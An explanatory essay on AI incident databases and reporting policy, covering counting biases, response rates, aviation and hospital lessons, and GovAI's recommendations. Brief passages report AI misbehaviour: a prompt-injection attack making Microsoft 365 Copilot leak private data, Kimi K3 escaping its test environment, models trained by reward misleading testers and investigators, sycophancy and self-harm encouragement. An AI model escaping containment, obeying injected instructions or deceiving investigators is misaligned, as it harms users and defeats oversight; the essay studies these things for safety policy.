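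The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a rise of 55%. As with the crash counts, a higher total doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it combines three quantities, which can move in different directions:

entries = uses × harm per use × share of harm recorded

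Suppose benefits offices across a country adopt chatbots, and an incident database creates a separate entry for each harmed claimant whose story reaches it. After the first year, the software firms fix the chatbots' worst faults, while a lawsuit makes newspapers much more interested in the subject.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that harm a claimant | 0.5% | 0.1% |
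| Claimants harmed | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those cases that reach the database | 0.2% | 1.25% |
| Entries | 10 | 25 |

The number of entries rises by 150%, even though the number of people harmed falls by 60% and the risk in each conversation falls by 80%. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because more people use the system but each use is less harmful. An analyst needs separate estimates of use and harm to recognise it. Comparing trends instead of totals helps if the share of harm that gets recorded stays about the same, but in this example that share rises sixfold.

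The share of incidents that a database records can change for several reasons. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories. It also found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors. Seven entries concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, perhaps because a small team of editors had taken an interest in it. Compilers found some early entries in the first three pages of Google results, according to the AIID's account of its history.

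Late reporting also leaves recent counts incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AIID. The total for 2025 may therefore keep rising, and Stanford HAI warns that the database revises figures for earlier years too.

Entries also differ enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, presumably almost all from three entries that describe a widespread problem. Another three of the 12 reported safety tests in which researchers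 prompted the harmful answers themselves.

A sixfold rise in entries is a poor guide to any of this. It doesn't show how many vulnerable people used chatbots each year, and the upper end of the 2025 estimate is 11 times the lower end.

### Entries that do not fit the form

Even if newspapers reported every harm, editors would still have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, described four recurring difficulties when the database held about 750 incidents:

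- Unclear timing: Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say when that incident began, or whether it has ended for children who went into foster care.
- Repetition: a translation program can make the same sexist error for thousands of people. Editors could create thousands of entries or just one.
- Harm to society: YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. The effect on politics may be serious even if nobody can point to an individual victim.
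- Facts that nobody outside can establish: editors may not know which version of a model was involved or how many people it affected. Sometimes the developer doesn't know either, because the logs no longer exist.

The editors have since settled some of these questions. Under the October 2026 guide, a disinformation campaign can have one entry for the whole campaign and separate entries for its most important episodes. A study that reports a statistical pattern without identifiable events normally counts as an "issue" rather than an incident.

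In 2024 the editors generally included harm to society as a whole, so the YouTube case has an entry, but a similar study might not get one today. The three safety tests in the self-harm search would probably not qualify under the current rules either, because the guide normally excludes errors confined to testing. Such changes make the rules clearer but the yearly totals harder to compare.

Paeth and colleagues report that detailed definitions and repeated revisions made annotators more consistent in judging harm, but they still sometimes disagreed. Annotators' cultural and personal experience affected their judgement, particularly about harms that nobody can observe directly, such as damage to someone's dignity.

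### Why causes are missing

A newspaper that didn't know about the old income limit might still report that the benefits chatbot gave claimants wrong answers. A developer who read the resulting database entry could not tell whether to check the documents, the instructions or the underlying model.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a Carnegie Mellon University presentation, Turri (2026) gives three reasons why AI incidents are hard to understand. A system's behaviour depends on where an organisation uses it and with what data. A fault can enter at many points, including during a data update, retraining or a repair after an earlier incident. And even someone who can see what a model did may be unable to work out why.

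Aviation databases have better sources than the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors have no power to question staff or demand logs. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates each accident it records (Turri and Dzombak, 2022). A separate system holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others.

Richards and colleagues cite an AI case that shows how much an investigation can reveal. Macrae (2022) identified 24 sources of risk behind the first driverless-car crash to kill a pedestrian, some of them organisational and cultural. Regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which rarely happens after incidents involving chatbots.

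Some researchers have tried to infer causes from news reports. By 2024, annotators had analysed the technical failures behind 188 AIID incidents, marking each cause as either "known" or "potential". These labels show which causes are uncertain, but a plausible guess about why another company's model failed is weak evidence for a developer deciding whether to change its own.

### What happened afterwards

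The AI Incident Database's editors hoped that companies would supply the missing details. In 2023 they began to tag official responses, in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident and ideally explains its cause and how to prevent another. They give the example of a Facebook report about a network of fake accounts, in which the company clearly described the incident and the clean-up but didn't say how it would prevent another.

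Richards and colleagues examined the results in March 2025. Of 962 incidents, 48 had at least one report tagged as a response, for a total of 163 such reports (one passage gives the total as 64, but 163 fits the paper's other figures). Only five of these reports met the database's definition of a response. Most of the rest described what victims, parents or lawmakers did, or quoted companies that had answered questions from journalists or regulators. For example, when a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could adjust it.

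The official responses included a blog post by Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. Richards and colleagues found that companies promised to learn from these incidents but did not explain what they had learned. No company appeared to have sent its response directly to the database.

Companies may have published other responses that nobody submitted or tagged, so developers may have admitted problems more than five times. The data also end before OpenAI published its accounts of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The second account explained likely causes in some detail.

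Companies that both built and operated the system were involved in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with tagged responses. With only 48 incidents, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers also found no responses from large developers to incidents involving products that other businesses had built on their language models. If that pattern holds, the laboratory whose model the benefits chatbot uses would be unlikely to comment.

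Popchanovska and colleagues asked more broadly what anyone reportedly did after an incident. They took one news article for each of their 9,705 entries and had a language model extract the actions. The model found actions in 6,902 articles, and a second step sorted 6,893 of these articles into 32 kinds of response, with up to five kinds per article.

| Reported response | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
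| Investigating the incident | 43% | 33% | 30% |
| Reporting or disclosing the incident | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Action by courts or police, including lawsuits | 22% | 22% | 24% |

Denial or avoidance appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries in each collection. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably too low, because companies that stay silent seldom make the news. The collections probably also miss unannounced engineering fixes, while lawsuits are easy for reporters to find.

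The study found at least one action for 95% of AIID entries. It counted a police inquiry, a lawsuit or a company's promise as an action, whether or not the developer ever acknowledged the incident. One entry consisted of an executive's remark, "I heard your protest, thank you," and the removal of the protester from the hall. The 95% figure therefore does not necessarily contradict the five official responses that Richards and colleagues found.

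The percentages are approximate in other ways. An incident could appear in more than one collection and be counted each time. Two people who sorted 300 entries by hand chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, so the model is a reasonable tool for broad comparisons.

None of these figures shows whether a response worked. In a case much like the benefits example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused a refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$812. Reports of the case don't establish whether Air Canada fixed the chatbot, or how many other customers believed the same answer.

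### Do developers use the databases?

The collections are most useful for finding examples. A team assessing the benefits chatbot could look up earlier cases of bad advice, find the Air Canada case, and ask whether its own documents might be out of date. Researchers can also compare incidents with developers' worries or with companies' warnings to investors. According to research cited by Richards and colleagues, an undergraduate course that used AIID entries gave students a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency about them.

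Mengesha and colleagues suggest using recorded harm as a lower limit on the true total. This is sensible for well-documented cases such as driverless-car crashes. In other cases, the limit is reliable only if the allegations it is based on are true.

Readers can easily mistake the databases for stronger evidence than they are. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study". They found that statistical models alone were not good enough for such judgements, so they propose that panels of experts make them with help from statistics on use and reporting delays.

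The AIID's founders wanted product managers, risk officers and engineers to learn from other companies' mistakes. Paeth and colleagues say they have advised companies that wanted to set up their own incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people working on AI risk, including some in industry, who wanted to know which harms were becoming more common. But neither paper measures how often developers consult the public databases, or shows that a developer changed a product because of an entry. Richards and colleagues conclude that the AIID is currently more valuable for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for preventing them.

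In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) identifies liability as one obstacle to better records of accidents. Companies share information about security flaws more readily than information about accidents. The duty to check incident databases under the EU's Code of Practice covers only serious incidents involving a developer's own models, so it does not extend to learning from other developers' incidents.

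## What makes incident reporting lead to safer systems?

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, already had access to data that showed the danger. FlightGlobal reported that helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", said Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigated the crash.

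More reports would probably not have helped. Somebody had to notice the pattern and move the helicopters.

### When reports pile up

Gizmodo notes that the near-collisions were reviewed case by case. Viewed alone, a close pass that ends safely can look like proof that pilots are good at avoiding each other, even when hundreds in the same place suggest a badly placed route. The FAA's rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone was doing these reviews at the airport, as Homendy (2026) testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns, and the FAA did not act on their recommendations. The NTSB included these failures in the probable cause of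 the accident.

About six weeks after the crash, the FAA made a simple change that was part of the remedy: it removed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route from its charts.

Hospitals have had similar trouble. Many countries have systems for reporting medical incidents, but *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* notes that the same harms, such as medication errors, falls and pressure ulcers, recur year after year. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals, in which 7% of stays involved preventable harm. Reporting may still have helped, since nobody knows how many patients would have been harmed without it. But Stein and colleagues cite research showing that reporting in health care works best when hospitals connect it to standard corrective actions. The SAFE Loop is an attempt to do this by redesigning a hospital's reporting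 system around feedback and action.

Stein and colleagues also note that accident investigations by safety boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, although only in high-income countries. Poorer countries may lack the money or the regulators to carry out the boards' recommendations.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and health care. They describe seven choices that designers of an AI incident reporting system would face.

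| Choice | Main options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn from incidents, or hold companies to account | Fear of penalties makes people less candid, but without penalties a careless company has less reason to change |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies or outsiders; a regulator or another body | More sources give a fuller picture but more duplicates; a regulator can act on a report, but people may trust a body without that power more |
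| Type of incident | Safety, security or violations of rights | One system can handle events of several types, but details of a security flaw can help attackers, while details of a safety hazard help others avoid it |
| How far the harm has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or actual harm | Earlier stages give more warning but can produce too many reports to read |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsion reaches reluctant companies, usually only for severe harm; voluntary reports can reveal smaller problems, but companies can stay out |
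| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity protects people from retaliation, but investigators can't ask them further questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or action by a regulator | Wider disclosure spreads the lesson but may expose private or commercial information |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. Industries that want both can run several systems. Wei and Heim report that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its compulsory rules. Using several sources can also give good coverage. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten smaller systems supplement the main one.

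Having too many separate reporting systems also makes it hard to combine the data. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids some of this by acting as a single point of contact for events such as chemical spills and railway accidents and passing each report to the right agency. A single point of contact would suit the benefits chatbot, because a claimant who got a wrong answer can hardly know whether it was a safety incident or a violation of rights, or which company's model was at fault.

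Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of incident reporting with its benefits, and they accept that other methods might achieve the same goals better.

### Confidential reports or public ones?

The best-known argument for confidentiality comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the people involved, and with some exceptions the regulator, the FAA, can't use the reports to punish anyone. People have sent more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim note that some contained information unavailable anywhere else. For example, a pilot who misheard an instruction may be the only person who knows why the aircraft turned the wrong way. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

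This approach has also failed elsewhere. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the FAA involving the industry early. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share data about their models. Aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

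Fear of being sued can also discourage candour. If a laboratory reports that its staff saw the first warning signs in May and let a test continue, other laboratories could learn a lot from the admission, but a lawyer for someone the test harmed could use it against the laboratory. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not order the report's release, though the survey measured their intentions rather than their behaviour. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would hurt both investigators and victims.

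Regulators can discourage reporting without suing anyone. In England, they have used incident reports to assess hospital safety, which can penalise hospitals for reporting candidly. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined this practice.

There is also good evidence for accountability. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have protected data better because they did not want to report losing it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

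Secrecy can protect honest employees, but it can also conceal dangerous products. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have offered companies full confidentiality.

Confidential reporting and public disclosure both have merit, and aviation combines them. A pilot can report a mistake in confidence, but after a fatal crash the NTSB holds public hearings and publishes its findings. A reporting system for AI could similarly give lab staff a confidential channel for near misses and require a public account of serious harm. Courts could also refuse to admit a company's incident report as evidence while still ordering the company to hand over its logs. Injured people could still try to prove their case, but they would lose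 the company's own explanation, which may be the hardest evidence for them to reconstruct.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The break-ins and other agent incidents of 2026 led to new proposals. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the Hugging Face breach in July to argue for better information-sharing requirements. In September GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations for US states and the EU:

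1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by testing safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
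7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Including near misses gives investigators many more incidents to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. An authority that received 6,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each would need about seven full-time staff, which is affordable. But agents can act thousands of times in one episode, so officials could receive more reports than they could use if each action counted separately. If every post on the German wiki had counted, OpenAI would have had to file about 17,000 reports on that case alone. A sensible rule would require one report per pattern of behaviour.

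Too many warnings can also make people ignore the important ones. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive provide no useful information, which may slow their response to a real emergency. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping those three activities separate, because a system that tries to do everything becomes too broad to act on. The forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow rules. But its argument is reasonable, since an urgent warning about an attack should not wait behind reports of routine near misses.

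The second recommendation fills a gap in an earlier proposal. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, and called for a compulsory system, but only for incidents after deployment. Such a system could have missed most of the 2026 cases, which happened during training or testing. An authority could receive reports about unreleased models in confidence and publish the cause of a failure without describing how the company trained the model. This could address any concerns companies have about revealing trade secrets to competitors.

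Independent investigations take a lot of time and money. The NTSB spent a year investigating the Washington collision and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, so an AI equivalent could examine only a few cases in that much depth. Such a body would be most useful where a company has reason to avoid a question, such as why its managers ignored a warning. Wei and Heim think the NTSB gets cooperation partly because it can't punish anyone, and partly because companies that take part get access to information about the accident.

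Tracing agents would help victims like Hugging Face, which at first did not know whose agents had broken in. Stein and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers that show which developer is accountable. That could work for a company's own agents, but someone running a modified open-weight model could probably remove the identifier.

Regulators could decide what data developers should keep by starting from the questions an investigator will ask. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to three kinds of cause: the system itself, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as the tools it could use; and errors in how it handled the task, such as misreading a request. The paper describes an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot in which testers hid instructions in an email and got the agent to reveal a user's private information. An investigator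 could see the leak from the agent's output alone, but would need the email to see that an outsider had caused it. Keeping such records costs money and threatens privacy, but a legal duty to keep them would stop companies from deleting them to avoid lawsuits.

GovAI proposes only a trial of safe harbours, which makes sense given the contrasting results in aviation and rail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, also suggests protection from liability that arises from reporting. In a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. Any protection would need limits, or a company could report an incident mainly to avoid paying for the damage.

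The NTSB already does something like the follow-up in the last recommendation. It can't force the FAA to act, but it publicly records whether the FAA has. After the collision, it marked its request to restrict the helicopter route as "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action", while its request for an alternative route stayed open. An AI authority could publish a similar record cheaply, leaving out technical details that would help attackers or competitors.

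### Open models and agents

GovAI's recommendations would improve rules that apply mainly to a few large developers. Matias and Zhang argue that those rules cover the wrong set of systems. New York, for example, defines a frontier model partly by how much computing power and money went into training it. A smaller model that can browse the web and make payments may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang want the law to take into account how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

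This would bring in many more products. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were meant to work in unconstrained environments. Tech Policy Press reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

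Matias and Zhang call for reports from the whole supply chain. There is a precedent in pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments contribute information, according to Wei and Heim. For AI, that might mean reports from cloud companies, hospitals and benefits offices. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favour a combined system in which government, industry and non-profit groups use a common standard and members of the public can report voluntarily.

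A broad duty to report would burden small firms, and a hobbyist whose agent did something illegal would have little reason to report it. Large laboratories also have the best records of what their own models did, so it is reasonable to start with them, as long as nobody assumes that their reports describe the whole field. Matias and Zhang say that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reporting less burdensome and setting strict rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

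They also warn that training by reward can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. If they are right, an investigator should treat a model's account of an incident as weak evidence and check it against independent logs.

### Problems that better laws would not solve

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists unanswered questions at each stage, from defining an incident to learning from it. Some seemingly minor ones would affect every report. For example, the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it. In the benefits case, the end date could be the day the firm corrected the income limit or the day the last claimant received the missing money. The Commission also focuses on users when describing who was affected,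 so a report might leave out the claimants' children.

Guidance differs on how much a first report should say about causes. The Commission asks a few open questions and leaves the root cause to a later report, while the OECD suggests detailed categories from the start. The Commission's approach is easier for a company that has only just discovered a problem, but vague answers are of little use unless an investigation follows.

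Software alone won't find every incident. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Unlike older high-risk industries, AI has no widely used system for tracking near misses. Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting template and monitoring guidelines, but point out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

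### What injured people get

A system that prevents future incidents may not help people who have already been harmed. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| A lawsuit or other legal action | 17% |
| A punishment, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
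| A change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

A statement could be an apology or a denial. Xiao and colleagues group punishment and compensation together as "remedy", which occurred in 15% of incidents. That figure overstates how often victims got help, because fines generally go to the authorities.

Compensation appeared in only 65 cases. The delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over misleading tipping practices, and a court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. Companies may have paid other people privately, and some lawsuits were still open. The language model labeled responses with only 87% accuracy, so the small percentages are rough. But even if the true share were twice as high, nearly nine in ten incidents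 would have ended without a known payment.

People who were harmed mostly appeared in the records as protesters or plaintiffs. Xiao and colleagues found that they had little influence over whether anyone paid compensation, how much, or what changed afterwards. Only 29% of incidents involved action by more than one group, such as a company and a regulator.

A safety board that received a confidential report about the benefits chatbot might warn every firm with a similar chatbot to check its income limits, but the claimants whom the chatbot turned away could still be left without their money. To claim what they are owed, they would need to know that the chatbot had been wrong and have some record of what it told them. A reporting law could help by requiring the office to contact them and the firm to keep the conversations, even if the report to the board stayed confidential.
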